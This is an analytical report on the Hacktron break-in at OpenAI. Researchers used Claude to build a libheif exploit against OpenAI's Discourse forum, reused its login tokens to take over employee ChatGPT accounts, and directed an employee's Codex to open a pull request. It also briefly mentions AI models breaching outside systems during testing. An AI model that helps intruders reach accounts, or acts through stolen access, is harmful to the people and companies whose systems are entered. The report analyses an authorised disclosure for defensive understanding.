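# Hacktron's Claude-assisted access to OpenAI employee accounts and code: the September 2026 disclosure

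## The parties, the systems and how the story became public

On 25 July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small company that sells security testing, took over the ChatGPT accounts of several employees of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They used one of those accounts to propose a change to OpenAI's private code, but OpenAI did not accept the change. The researchers reached the accounts through the server of OpenAI's public discussion forum, which they got into with help from Claude, a family of AI models made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

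The researchers published their own account some seven weeks later in *Hacking OpenAI*, a post on Hacktron's blog (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026). It describes how they combined two flaws. A flaw in image-decoding software gave them control of the forum, and a flaw in OpenAI's login system then let them get from the forum into people's ChatGPT accounts.

### Hacktron and the three researchers

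The names on the post are the online handles of Harsh Jaiswal (who led the work), Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, in that order. Jaiswal and Pedhapati founded Hacktron with Zayne Zhang, its chief executive, who is not one of the post's authors. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) placed the three researchers in India.

Jaiswal and Pedhapati had found serious software flaws before. According to the biographies in Hacktron's *Team*, Jaiswal has hunted flaws for rewards since 2016, and earned $115,000 from Meta and $50,000 from Apple for finding ways to run commands on their servers. Pedhapati presented research in 2022 that compromised 20 widely used applications, including Microsoft Teams, and later found critical flaws in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. Maini has no biography there. A company's account of its own founders will flatter them, but their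 record matters when estimating what Claude contributed, because the people instructing it were experts and Pedhapati's 2022 work came before ChatGPT existed.

Hacktron is a young company. *AI-powered Cybersecurity*, a page from the University of Cambridge's investment arm, which invested in Hacktron, reports a first funding round of $2.9 million and revenue of about $240,000 in the first nine months. Hacktron's most ambitious service is a continuous, authorised attack on a customer's whole organisation, at a negotiated price, to show how a real intruder would get in. It also searches customers' source code for exploitable flaws, at about $500 per 100,000 lines, and checks proposed code changes from $40 per developer a month. It builds these products around AI, and tells investors and customers that attackers already use AI and that occasional testing is no longer enough.

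One could hardly design a better advertisement for such a firm than a break-in at OpenAI.

### The systems along the route

The forum, at community.openai.com, is a public site where users ask for help with OpenAI's products and discuss them. It runs on Discourse, a widely used discussion-board program. The program's maker, also called Discourse, hosts the site for OpenAI. Anyone who breaks into the forum is therefore breaking into Discourse's servers, even though the address carries OpenAI's name.

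Visitors can log in to the forum with their OpenAI account through single sign-on, which lets one login work for several services. The forum never sees the visitor's password. OpenAI's login server checks the visitor's identity and issues a token, a string of characters that works as a temporary pass. If intruders capture tokens at the forum, the damage depends on what else those tokens give access to. rootxharsh and colleagues write that they targeted the forum because they suspected it would lead further into OpenAI's services.

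To test that suspicion they first needed remote code execution, the ability to run their own commands on someone else's server. This is among the most serious things a software flaw can allow, because an attacker can often read whatever the server handles, including logins. The flaw they used was in libheif, an open-source library that decodes HEIF images, a common format for phone photos. To get in through a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, a program or file that uses the flaw to gain access, and writing one can be much harder than finding the flaw. Claude's role becomes important at this step.

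Besides the forum, the systems involved were ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can read code and propose changes to it. Both can use connectors, which users set up to let ChatGPT or Codex access other services on their behalf, such as GitHub (a site where companies store and manage code), the workplace chat service Slack, or email. Someone who takes over an account with connectors may therefore be able to use the connected services as well as read old conversations. The researchers describe the possible reach as huge, but they present most of it only as a possibility, and the connection they demonstrated was GitHub.

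Through GitHub, Hacktron reached OpenAI's monorepo, openai/openai, a single large repository that holds the code of many projects. Hacktron opened pull request number 1,186,742 there. A pull request is a proposed change that takes effect only if someone accepts it, so it can prove access without altering the code. GitHub numbers pull requests and reports of problems in a single sequence, so the number gives a fair idea of how much work passes through the repository.

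A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws found within stated rules. The scope is the list of systems and actions that those rules permit. Many programmes also offer a safe harbour, which is the company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. OpenAI takes reports through Bugcrowd and Discourse takes them through HackerOne, and Hacktron filed with both. OpenAI paid $6,500, which makes Hacktron's work look more clearly authorised than it was, because OpenAI's rules excluded testing of the forum.

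### How the account came out

A small part of the story became public on July 28, when Discourse published a security advisory with instructions for people who run its software on their own machines. The OpenAI side came out in a post dated September 13.

The Wall Street Journal reported the break-in on the evening of Thursday the 17th. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 had posted a summary, *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), by early afternoon on the 18th in Beijing. More coverage in English followed within hours. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, ran a report from the Turkish agency Anadolu, *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). In the security press, Waqas (2026) published *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty*. CBS News had published *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026)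 by late morning in New York.

The post's date does not settle whether anyone outside Hacktron could read it before the 17th. The page's publication record gives 13 September at exactly midnight, which looks like a date someone typed in rather than a log of the release time. CBS News wrote that the researchers disclosed the breach "on Sunday", which agrees with the 13th, but its reporter was writing on the 18th and may have taken the date from the post. The link in that article carries tracking tags from a founder's promotion on X, labelled "openai-launch", so Hacktron planned some kind of launch, but the tags do not show the day.

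Hacktron's post is dated the 13th, but wide attention began on the evening of the 17th. Hacktron may have published the post quietly on the 13th and promoted it later in the week, or it may have held the post until the Journal was ready and left the earlier date in place. The second explanation seems slightly more likely because four days of silence about a break-in at OpenAI would be a little surprising, though small firms do publish things that nobody notices.

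The two flaws were in an image decoder and a login system, not in a language model, and either could have caused trouble at a company that had nothing to do with AI. CBS News, however, wrote that researchers had hacked "OpenAI's ChatGPT tool" and tied the case to worries about how vulnerable large language models are to attack. According to the Chinese summary, the Journal drew a more accurate lesson about the complexity of modern computer systems and the difficulty of defending them.

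The Hacktron case was also easy to confuse with incidents in the news that summer. In the Hacktron case people chose the target and directed the models, whereas in the July 2026 incidents OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models entered outside systems during tests (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*; Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). 凤凰网 opened its summary with the attack on Hugging Face, an AI company, and Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) put the researchers under one headline with break-ins by Google's model.

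There is still a connection, but it concerns skill rather than intent. In NPR's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), published on 1 August, Stamos, of the company Corridor, took the models' conduct as a warning of what hacking would look like in six months. Stamos had in mind criminals and state-sponsored groups using downloadable models whose safeguards they could strip out. Hacktron's researchers were neither criminals nor state-sponsored, and they used a commercial model. But they had already directed it against a frontier AI company a week before the interview appeared.

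### The evidence and the interests behind it

The fullest account is Hacktron's own post. It is first-hand and detailed, with a timeline that gives hours as well as days, but Hacktron had much to gain from an impressive story. In the post, Hacktron invites companies worried about the same image library to write to it for help, and presents the OpenAI work as the start of a longer investigation into that library, published as HEIF Heist. The $6,500 looks small beside the value of that publicity. It is less than 3% of the revenue that Hacktron reported for its first nine months, and a fraction of what Jaiswal had earned from Meta for a single line of work. This does not make the account false. A security firm that invented a break-in at a named company, and cited a numbered pull request that the company could look up, would soon lose its business. The commercial motive is a reason for care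 over the post's emphasis, over words like "huge", and over what the researchers could have done rather than what they did.

The researchers removed the link to the pull request from the post at OpenAI's request, and the timeline includes a comment from OpenAI on what the bounty was for. OpenAI therefore had a chance to object to the central claim, and it treated the finding as real in its comment. This helps corroborate the central claim, though not every detail in the post.

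The rest of OpenAI's position comes through the Journal. As 凤凰网 relays it, the company reviewed its GitHub records and found "limited" reading of information from private repositories. OpenAI is best placed to know what was read, because nobody else can inspect the logs, but it also has the most to lose and an obvious interest in calling the access "limited". The timing was also awkward, because in the same week its president, Greg Brockman, said that OpenAI had carried out a serious security audit after the Hugging Face attack and had found and fixed serious problems. OpenAI also has reason to insist on the limits of its bounty programme, because a company that appears to reward attacks on its suppliers will get more of them and will have to answer to the suppliers.

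Discourse also told the Journal that it fixed the flaw the day it learned about the problem. It hosts forums for other customers and supplies software to people who run their own, so it needs both groups to believe that it acts quickly. Anthropic's position is odder, because the story demonstrates its models' ability through a break-in at a competitor. The researchers had used a version of Claude that Anthropic opens only to qualified security practitioners. Anthropic can cite that restriction as a safeguard, though critics can point to the break-in itself.

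The Journal's account of what the monorepo contains comes from unnamed people said to be familiar with OpenAI's systems. They told the paper that the monorepo holds methods for making OpenAI's models run faster and more efficiently, but probably not the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Hacktron's researchers could not have supplied this, since they say they avoided looking. The sources may well be right, but readers cannot tell whether they wanted to play the incident up or down, and the description could serve either purpose. Much of the remaining detail in the Journal's story comes from the researchers themselves, so its agreement with their post is not independent confirmation.

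On 6 November 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Hacktron to find vulnerabilities in its systems, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. Hacktron advertises the partnership at the top of its website. Since then Hacktron has had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, and OpenAI has had a reason to present the researchers as capable and responsible. The post and the September statements came before the announcement, when the two companies had less reason to speak well of each other, although nothing public shows when they began discussing a partnership.

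## Hacktron's timeline from first look to resolved report

Hacktron first looked at the forum's image uploads on Thursday 23 July 2026 and opened a pull request in OpenAI's repository on Saturday 25 July. OpenAI closed the report on 1 September. Times of day come from the timeline in Hacktron's post, where rootxharsh and colleagues use UTC. In July, UTC is seven hours ahead of San Francisco and five and a half hours behind India.

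That timeline begins on the 25th, but further down the post the researchers say they started on the 23rd. *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article for the German site KIberblick, dates the steps on the 24th.

- 23 July: The researchers began to review how Discourse handles uploaded images. They had Claude Opus 4.8 inspect the copy of libheif that Discourse installs, and the model found that it lacked some security fixes.
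- 24 July: Opus 4.8 wrote an exploit that worked only with a standard memory protection switched off. Several more sessions failed to produce a reliable one for Discourse's normal settings. That evening Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took up to three hours on the same task to produce an exploit that worked on a local test machine.
- 25 July, 05:00 to 06:00 UTC: Hacktron gained remote code execution on the forum, along with administrator access.
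- 25 July, 08:00 to 10:00: After confirming that the problem reached other OpenAI products, the team sent OpenAI a report through Bugcrowd.
- 25 July, 13:30 to 15:30: The researchers got into employee accounts and opened the pull request. They added these findings to the report they had already filed, and wrote to friends at OpenAI on X.
- 25 July, about 15:30: They stopped all testing.
- 25 July, 22:49: OpenAI replied to the report, confirming that it had fixed the problem on its side.
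- 25 July, no hour given: Hacktron reported the image flaw to Discourse, which published its advisory on 28 July.
- 1 September: OpenAI paid the $6,500 and marked the report resolved.

Only OpenAI's reply is timed to the second (22:49:45), and Hacktron probably copied that time from the Bugcrowd record and reconstructed the rest. The other entries are windows one or two hours wide, so any calculation based on them gives a range.

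OpenAI took 38 days to mark the report resolved, but it confirmed its fix on the first day. The September date is therefore when OpenAI closed the report, not when the accounts became safe. Hacktron's post is dated 12 days later, which fits the usual practice of waiting for a company to close a report before publishing.

### Less than 72 hours

Hacktron says it took 72 hours to get from "initial discovery" to OpenAI's repository. It dates the discovery to 23 July but doesn't give a time. The longest possible interval is 63.5 hours, from midnight UTC at the start of that day to 15:30 on the 25th. If the researchers meant 23 July in Indian time, their day began five and a half hours earlier, and the longest interval becomes 69 hours. The shortest is 37.5 hours, from just before midnight UTC at the end of the 23rd to 13:30 on the 25th.

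The claim therefore holds on any of these readings, and is modest. If the researchers had started at 10 a.m. India time, they would have needed 57 to 59 hours.

The researchers spent most of that time getting into the forum. Getting from the forum to the repository took between seven and a half and ten and a half hours, during which they also wrote and filed their report to OpenAI.

The count leaves out the preparation. rootxharsh and colleagues write that they began looking for flaws at frontier AI companies "a few months" before they published, which may or may not have been long before July. They had also examined Discourse in the past and judged it a hard target, so they turned to a component it depends on. They had studied OpenAI's services closely enough to suspect that the forum would give them further access. A team that started from nothing on 23 July would presumably have needed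 longer. The count also doesn't measure labour, because it includes any time the three spent asleep or waiting for a model to finish.

Press accounts mostly repeated the 72-hour figure without these qualifications. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026), on the blog of the security company Malwarebytes, correctly describes it as the time from investigating an image-processing flaw to reaching an internal repository. CBS News quoted Hacktron's sentence in full, but the article's summary described the 72 hours as the time needed to penetrate ChatGPT. According to Hacktron's timeline, the team had confirmed the effect on other OpenAI products by 10:00 on the 25th, several hours before it reached the repository.

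### Roughly 14 hours

Hacktron puts OpenAI's confirmation "roughly 14 hours" after its first submission. Counting back exactly 14 hours from 22:49:45 puts the submission at about 08:50, within the 08:00 to 10:00 window. A report filed at 08:00 would make the interval 14 hours and 50 minutes, and one filed at 10:00 would make it 12 hours and 50 minutes. Deutscher (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* that OpenAI released a patch "within 14 hours", which is slightly firmer than Hacktron's wording supports.

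The 14 hours end with OpenAI's reply announcing the fix, which OpenAI must have finished before replying. The repair therefore took somewhat less than 14 hours, but nobody has published the exact time.

The report reached OpenAI in San Francisco between 1 and 3 a.m. local time on a Saturday, and the confirmation went out at 3:49 that afternoon. Between about 6:30 and 8:30 that morning, Hacktron opened the pull request, updated the report and began writing to friends at OpenAI. Measured from that stage, the fix took between seven hours 20 minutes and nine hours 20 minutes. OpenAI may have started work overnight, or only after the private messages and unexpected pull request alerted staff. The published times fit both possibilities, so the 14 hours show that OpenAI acted within a day, on a weekend, but are little evidence of how well its ordinary reporting channel works at night.

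### Whether the report came before the employee accounts

According to Hacktron's timeline, the researchers used the employee accounts between three and a half and seven and a half hours after reporting to OpenAI. This order bears on whether the later testing had permission, but several articles reverse it. The Express Tribune wrote that Hacktron reached the repository before reporting the flaws. *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026), a critical post on a personal blog, also puts the pull request first and says the researchers then stopped and reported.

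Hacktron reported the initial vulnerability before the pull request and sent a second report, with the evidence from the employee accounts, after it. Someone who read only the opening of its post would naturally conclude that all the reporting came last, because the researchers describe the accounts and the pull request before writing that they "immediately reported the initial vulnerability".

The 14 hours between the submission and the fix, which Trent also repeats, fit Hacktron's timeline better than Trent's order of events. The pull request was made at 13:30 at the earliest, so a report filed after it would have left at most nine hours and 20 minutes before OpenAI's reply. If the published times are right, Trent's order and the 14 hours cannot both be. Deutscher, who gets other dates wrong, agrees with Hacktron here and says the researchers notified OpenAI about three hours after they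 broke into the forum, and took over an employee's account from there. The timeline allows two to five hours. Three hours is not "immediately", but it is hardly a long delay for a team that had to work out what it had found.

The window for the report, 08:00 to 10:00 UTC, is 13:30 to 15:30 in India, where CBS News placed the researchers. Hacktron gives those same figures, labelled as UTC, for the employee accounts and the pull request. This may well be a coincidence, but someone could also have copied an Indian time into the list without converting it. In that case, the report and the employee accounts would belong to the same two hours, and only Hacktron's wording would indicate which came first. That wording is fairly clear, since the researchers write that they updated an "existing" submission, and OpenAI, which can see when each message arrived, has not publicly corrected the hours. The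 matching figures are not enough to overturn the sequence, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on the length of the gap.

Hacktron had probably tested at least one of the forum's login tokens on ChatGPT before it reported anything, though that token could have been its own. Hacktron writes that it filed its report after confirming the effect on other products. According to 凤凰网's account of the Wall Street Journal's story, the researchers were surprised to find that the forum's tokens worked on ChatGPT, which they would have learned by trying one. The timeline therefore supports only the claim that Hacktron reported before it entered employee accounts.

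### The wrong month

Deutscher, writing for the technology news site SiliconANGLE, wrongly dates the whole episode to June. The article says the researchers built their first exploit on 23 June, and that on 24 June Anthropic released Opus 5 and OpenAI received the report. But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) appeared on the evening of 24 July, so the June dates would mean Hacktron used the model a month before its release.

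According to 凤凰网, Discourse told the Journal that it received notice of the problem on 25 July. This date comes from the company that received the report rather than from Hacktron, so July is right.

Even with the month corrected, Deutscher's chronology dates the report to OpenAI a day early. Time zones don't explain the difference, because between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC on the 25th it was the 25th in both California and India.

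Cornelißen's July dates match Hacktron's, but Cornelißen makes a different mistake, saying the post came out on 18 September, five days after the date on the post. Cornelißen's own article is from the 18th, which may explain the error.

### The evening Opus 5 came out

The release of Opus 5 is the only step that outsiders can date to the hour, yet accounts of the break-in disagree about it by a day. Cornelißen and Trent put it on the evening of 24 July. According to 凤凰网's account of the Journal's report, the attack began on 23 July, the first attempts failed, Anthropic released Opus 5 "that evening", and the model succeeded the next day. Taken literally, this puts the release on 23 July. The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price* gives both dates in one paragraph, saying the release was "on Thursday", which was 23 July, but also mentioning 24 July, a Friday.

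The launch coverage confirms 24 July as the release date of Opus 5. The technology site Engadget published Bonifacic (2026), *Anthropic says Opus 5 can nearly match its top-performing model*, at 17:00 UTC that day. Fortune published Forlini (2026), *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, in the same minute, at 1 p.m. in New York. Two newsrooms rarely do this unless a company has briefed them in advance and set a time for the announcement, so Anthropic very likely made the release public at 17:00 UTC.

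It was then 10 a.m. in San Francisco but 10:30 p.m. in India, which explains why accounts based on the researchers' experience refer to an evening. The Journal's version probably differs more because it condenses the events than because of a real disagreement. The researchers began on the 23rd and were still failing with Opus 4.8 on the 24th, and a summary that merges the two days attaches "that evening" to the wrong one.

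The correct release date makes the last stage look faster. Hacktron entered the forum between 05:00 and 06:00 on the 25th, 12 to 13 hours after the newer model's release at 17:00 on the 24th. In that time the researchers had to get the first exploit working, adapt it to the kind of server that Discourse uses, and attack the forum itself. Bradbury describes the exploit as the work of a night, which was literally true for people in India, where the interval began at 22:30 and ended between 10:30 and 11:30 the next morning. If the model had been released at the same hour on the 23rd, the interval would have been 36 to 37 hours, and the researchers would have spent the 24th struggling with the older model while the newer one was already available.

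## Where the two flaws lay and who repaired them

OpenAI alone was responsible for the flaw in its login system. The flaw in the image decoder passed through several organisations before it reached the forum, and each had some chance to remove it.

### The memory error in libheif

The decoder flaw was a heap buffer overflow. A program that decodes a photo sets aside memory for the result, and in an overflow it writes past the end of that space into memory that holds something else. An attacker can craft a file that exploits this to change what the program does, and sometimes to take control of it.

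When someone uploaded a HEIF photo, Discourse passed it to ImageMagick, a widely used image converter, which called libheif to decode it. The library came from Debian, a free version of Linux that Discourse used as the base for the software bundle it runs and distributes. As Cornelißen points out, libheif therefore doesn't appear in Discourse's own list of dependencies, and an automatic check of that list would have missed it.

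Responsibility starts with the developers of libheif. According to rootxharsh and colleagues, they had changed the faulty code the year before but had not documented the change as a security fix. A stable release of Debian keeps each program at roughly its original version so that updates don't break anything, and its packagers copy only important repairs into that version. They therefore have little reason to copy what looks like an ordinary code change. Debian didn't copy this one, and Discourse built on the version Debian supplied. Deutscher leaves Debian out and writes that Discourse failed to apply a year-old patch, which makes Discourse look more careless than it was.

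Debian and Discourse may still have had a clear warning by July. Cornelißen and Trent both identify the flaw as CVE-2026-32882, its number in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Cornelißen dates the entry to 19 May 2026 and gives libheif 1.22.0 as the first repaired version. If they have the right entry, the warning had been public for 65 days when Hacktron began work on 23 July. Mageia, another version of Linux, had already acted on it, releasing *Updated libheif packages fix security vulnerabilities* (2026) on 13 July. Debian released its repair on 8 August, two weeks after the break-in.

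The CVE number may be wrong. Debian's *CVE-2026-32882* describes an error that makes libheif read past the end of its memory, which can crash the program or leak nearby data. Reading alone doesn't let an attacker run commands, and rootxharsh and colleagues describe an error that also allowed writing. The catalogue entry may understate a flaw that turned out to be worse than its finders thought, or the number may belong to a different libheif flaw. Debian's *DSA-6417-1* covers twelve of them. But Trent attributes the number to Discourse's own confirmation of the problem, which makes a simple mix-up less likely. If the number is wrong, the undocumented change may have been the only clue, and it would be hard to blame anyone downstream for missing it.

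Debian still had work to do after the public warning. The person who reported a batch of libheif flaws to Debian wrote that version 1.22.0 should fix them all, but that nobody had assessed the older versions one by one. Packagers who stay on an older version have to check it for each flaw, then adapt each fix to the older code. This explains a delay of some weeks, though Mageia finished sooner.

It is also unclear whether Debian's ordinary updates would have reached the forum's copy of libheif. Trent writes that the forum ran on Debian 12 with libheif 1.19.7, and Cornelißen also pairs those versions, but Debian lists version 1.15.1 for Debian 12. The newer copy probably came from somewhere else, perhaps from Debian's optional collection of newer packages for older releases. If so, whoever assembled the bundle had taken on more of the responsibility for keeping libheif current. Waiting for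 Debian would not have helped anyway, because the August fix was for Debian 13, and Debian still listed Debian 12 as vulnerable after releasing that fix.

### Discourse's advisory and its repair dates

Discourse published its advisory, GHSA-vhm9-85gw-x335, on 28 July, 11 days before Debian's repair. It could evidently fix its own bundle without waiting for its supplier, so it could presumably have done so earlier if it had known it needed to.

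Trent gives the advisory's severity score as 8.8 out of 10, while Cornelißen gives 7.1 for the catalogue entry. The scores can both be right, because the lower one rates an error in a library that many programs use in different ways, and the higher one rates what the error allowed on a Discourse forum, where an intruder could take over the server. *HEIF Heist*, Hacktron's overview of its wider investigation, says an attacker had to be logged in, but that is a small obstacle on a forum open to the public. On the usual scale, 8.8 is "high", the level below "critical", though rootxharsh and colleagues call both flaws critical.

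Discourse replaced the vulnerable library and also sandboxed image processing, so that someone who takes over the image decoder can't easily reach the rest of the server. The sandboxing may prove more useful than the replacement, because there will be other errors in image decoders. If Discourse had sandboxed the decoder before 25 July, the researchers would probably have needed another flaw to get from a malicious photo to the forum's login tokens.

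Discourse fixed the forums it hosts, including OpenAI's. People who host Discourse themselves had to rebuild their installations. rootxharsh and colleagues warn that updating through the web interface might not be enough, because that can update Discourse but leave the old libheif in place. An administrator could therefore see a current Discourse version number and still be exposed.

The two companies give different dates for the repair. In Hacktron's timeline, Discourse answered the report on Sunday 26 July and had a fix ready by Monday the 27th. According to 凤凰网, Discourse told the Wall Street Journal that the repair was made on Saturday the 25th.

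Both may be right. Discourse could have protected its own servers on Saturday, even before replying to Hacktron, for instance by refusing HEIF files. It could then have spent two days preparing a repair for thousands of other administrators to install. Hacktron could see when Discourse replied and when it announced a fix, but not necessarily what Discourse's engineers had already changed on their own servers. This explanation seems the most likely, but it is a guess. The difference matters most to Discourse's other hosted customers. If Hacktron's dates describe the whole repair, their forums stayed open to the same attack for up to two more days. For people who host their own forums, the relevant date is 28 July or whenever they rebuilt.

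### HEIF Heist

After the Discourse finding, Hacktron looked for libheif in other companies' products. It published the results on 17 September, as Johnson reported in *Researchers use AI to find widespread software decoder flaw* (2026). The results cover a family of flaws across several versions of libheif and a related decoder. The affected products include Slack, Meta's main services, GitHub Enterprise and Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, published a fix on 25 August and switched off the affected image processing on sites it hosts, Cornelißen reports. GitHub repaired its Enterprise product, and the makers of the image library sharp published an advisory on GitHub, *GHSA-rgj7-g3m4-5g8c*, telling users to upgrade. Hacktron cites no public response from Slack or Meta. Some of its attacks succeeded only after thousands of uploads, yet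 as far as Hacktron knows, only Shopify noticed anything.

### The fault in OpenAI's single sign-on

rootxharsh and colleagues called the login flaw a "misconfiguration" in OpenAI's identity infrastructure. A login system can limit each token to one service, so that a token stolen from a forum works only there. Tokens taken from OpenAI's forum also worked on ChatGPT and Codex. If people had already logged in to the forum, an intruder could get into their accounts without them clicking on anything or making any mistake.

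Hacktron holds that this had nothing to do with Discourse, and that a break-in at any service offering the OpenAI login would have led to the same accounts. Cornelißen and Trent both repeat the claim. Hacktron is right about Discourse, which does not control what ChatGPT accepts as proof of identity. But the demonstration started from the forum, so it does not establish that any other service would have worked. Every connected service was a possible way in if the wrong setting applied to OpenAI's whole login server, but the others may have been safe if it applied only to the forum's entry on that server. OpenAI has not published enough to settle this.

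OpenAI repaired the fault on the day of the report. Because the login server runs only at OpenAI, no customer had to install anything, and there is no public advisory like the one from Discourse. Outsiders therefore don't know what OpenAI changed or how long the fault had existed before July. The speed fits Hacktron's description of a wrong setting, which an engineer can correct in minutes. It would also fit a stopgap, such as cutting the forum off from the login server while engineers worked on a full repair.

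According to Hacktron, the route from the forum login to the code repository ran through an employee's ChatGPT account and its GitHub connector. Deutscher places the fault in a login system that also controls employees' access to sensitive internal systems, which suggests instead that the forum login gave direct access to the repository. Correcting the tokens blocked access from the forum to the account but did not change how much a stolen account could reach, which depends on the connectors that OpenAI lets its employees set up.

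### Whose security failed

To get from a photo upload to the monorepo, the researchers needed a way into the forum, tokens that worked outside it, employees who had logged in there, and a connector from an employee's account to OpenAI's code. If any of these had been missing, they would have had to find another route. Discourse and its suppliers were responsible for the way into the forum, and OpenAI controlled the other three.

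That count supports the view of Trent, who puts most of the blame on OpenAI. Trent mainly argues that a login for a public help forum should never have given access to employees' work accounts. Without the login fault, Hacktron would have controlled only a discussion forum. That would have been serious for Discourse and its users, but it would not have made the front page of the Wall Street Journal or been considered a threat to frontier AI. Fixing the libheif flaw alone would have left the login fault open to the next person who broke into the forum some other way.

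Trent's other charge, poor patching, fits OpenAI less well. OpenAI didn't run the forum's server and could not have installed a new libheif on it. Trent partly concedes this by spreading the blame across Debian, which packaged the decoder, Discourse, which inherited it, and OpenAI, which put its employees' login in front of it. Only the login was OpenAI's decision, and that is again a matter of identity rather than patching. A company that can't patch a supplier's server has even more reason to assume that someone will eventually break into it.

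Hacktron's own publicity can give the impression that the decoder flaw alone was enough. *HEIF Heist* puts OpenAI's private repositories at the top of a list of things that "a bug" could have exposed, without mentioning there that the login fault was also necessary. Johnson's article likewise says the decoder flaw gave attackers access to an OpenAI repository, although it later explains that Hacktron combined two vulnerabilities. The post by rootxharsh and colleagues is the better guide because it names both flaws from the start.

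Pedhapati objects more broadly to a frontier AI company running on ordinary hosted services such as Slack and GitHub. The forum partly supports this objection, since it was a hosted service and the researchers got in through it. But the access they demonstrated didn't involve Slack, and they didn't break into GitHub, which accepted a request from an account with permission to make it. If OpenAI had kept its code on its own servers and connected Codex to them in the same way, the stolen account would have worked there too.

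Companies that run their own servers also have to patch them. GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies install themselves, was among the products in which Hacktron found a way to run commands. Discourse's hosted customers got the fix automatically, while those who hosted their own forums had to learn of the problem and rebuild. Pedhapati's objection is stronger when applied to what an account can access. Perhaps an account that anyone can log in to from the internet shouldn't lead to a frontier company's main repository, whoever owns the servers.

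OpenAI points to how quickly it fixed the fault, and Trent, otherwise a harsh critic, gives it credit for that. A quick repair limits what an intruder can do only after the company learns of the problem. Until the report, the route was open to anyone who found it, and OpenAI learned of it because the people using it chose to report it.

Greg Brockman has responded by pointing to the security audit that followed the Hugging Face attack. It is not publicly known whether that audit found the login fault. If the audit began before 25 July, it had not found the fault by that date, and if it began later, it is evidence only of what OpenAI has improved since.

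Brockman gives more detail in *The Defender's Window*, an undated post that looks ahead to the end of August and doesn't mention Hacktron. Brockman writes that OpenAI uses its models to search continuously for possible attack paths, including accounts with too many privileges and "unintentional trust boundaries". The latter phrase fairly describes a help forum whose tokens give access to ChatGPT. Brockman also advises other companies to begin their checks with internet-facing services and login systems, the two places where Hacktron found its flaws. So the programme is aimed at the right kind of problem, whatever it had covered by July.

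Brockman also sets a harder standard in the post, writing that OpenAI is designing systems in which several independent controls must fail at once before anything catastrophic happens. Hacktron reached the monorepo through two unrelated flaws, only one of which was in a system that OpenAI ran. To meet the standard, OpenAI would need to correct the tokens and also add some check between an employee's account and the code, such as a fresh login or a second person's approval before Codex could open the repository, so that one stolen token would no longer be enough to reach the code.

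## Which accounts and code were reached, and how much was read

Once inside the employee accounts, Hacktron is known to have tried to change only one thing in OpenAI's code, a documentation file. OpenAI found that someone also read a limited amount of information from private repositories. The researchers could have reached far more, but are not known to have done so.

### The employee accounts

rootxharsh and colleagues write that they compromised "multiple" employees' ChatGPT accounts. Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI*, a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, also has several accounts. But CBS News, Bradbury and International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describe access to one employee's account, as does the Wall Street Journal in 凤凰网's retelling.

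These versions probably describe different stages of the same work. According to 凤凰网, the researchers found users' login tokens on the forum's server, including some that belonged to OpenAI employees. Hacktron could therefore fairly call several accounts compromised even if it went on to use only one. This reading fits a later passage of Hacktron's post, quoted by Сизов, in which the researchers describe taking over a single employee's account. That employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's GitHub organisation, the shared account that holds the company's repositories.

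It would be useful to know whether the researchers logged in with the other employees' tokens or only held them. Opening a ChatGPT account normally shows a list of its past conversations, and an OpenAI employee's may well concern unreleased work. The researchers needed an account connected to GitHub, so unless the first one they tried was connected, they must have looked inside others.

Neither Hacktron's summary and timeline nor the press reports give the number of employee accounts reached, so "multiple" could mean two or twenty. They also omit the employees' names and roles. There is good reason to withhold the names, since the employees had done nothing wrong by logging in to their own company's forum. Their roles would have been informative, though. The staff who use a public help forum are probably mainly those who deal with customers and outside developers, yet at least one employee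 who had logged in there could open the company's main repository.

That employee may have been an engineer who happened to visit the forum, or access to the code may have been widespread within OpenAI. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI*, Reuters reported in November 2026 that five sources had described concerns about access to code, research documents and internal tools at the company. OpenAI replied that it keeps its sensitive systems protected. The Reuters report doesn't establish what this employee could see, but the more widely a company shares its code internally, the more employee accounts would give an intruder access to it.

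### The monorepo and the pull request

*Scaling Git at OpenAI*, an engineering post from November, has since confirmed that OpenAI works from a monorepo (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's engineers write that the monorepo's size and the demands on it had grown at "a staggering pace" over the past year. They say they built a new storage system, Pando, to handle this growth, so there is no reason to treat it as a response to Hacktron.

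rootxharsh and colleagues write of access to "internal OpenAI repositories", in the plural, but openai/openai is the only one they name in describing what they did. The employee had connected Codex to the whole GitHub organisation, so other repositories may have been open to them too.

The researchers instructed the employee's Codex to open the pull request. According to 凤凰网, the pull request was for a change to a documentation file, which explains code to its users. Even if OpenAI had accepted the change, it ordinarily would not have affected how any program runs.

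A pull request is good proof of access because outsiders cannot see a private repository or open a pull request in it. GitHub also records which account opened the request and when, so OpenAI could check the claim in its own records without trusting Hacktron. Sending OpenAI a copied file or a screenshot would have required the researchers to take some of the code. To open the pull request, they only had to give Codex an instruction.

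The pull request proves that someone got in, but it doesn't show what else they looked at.

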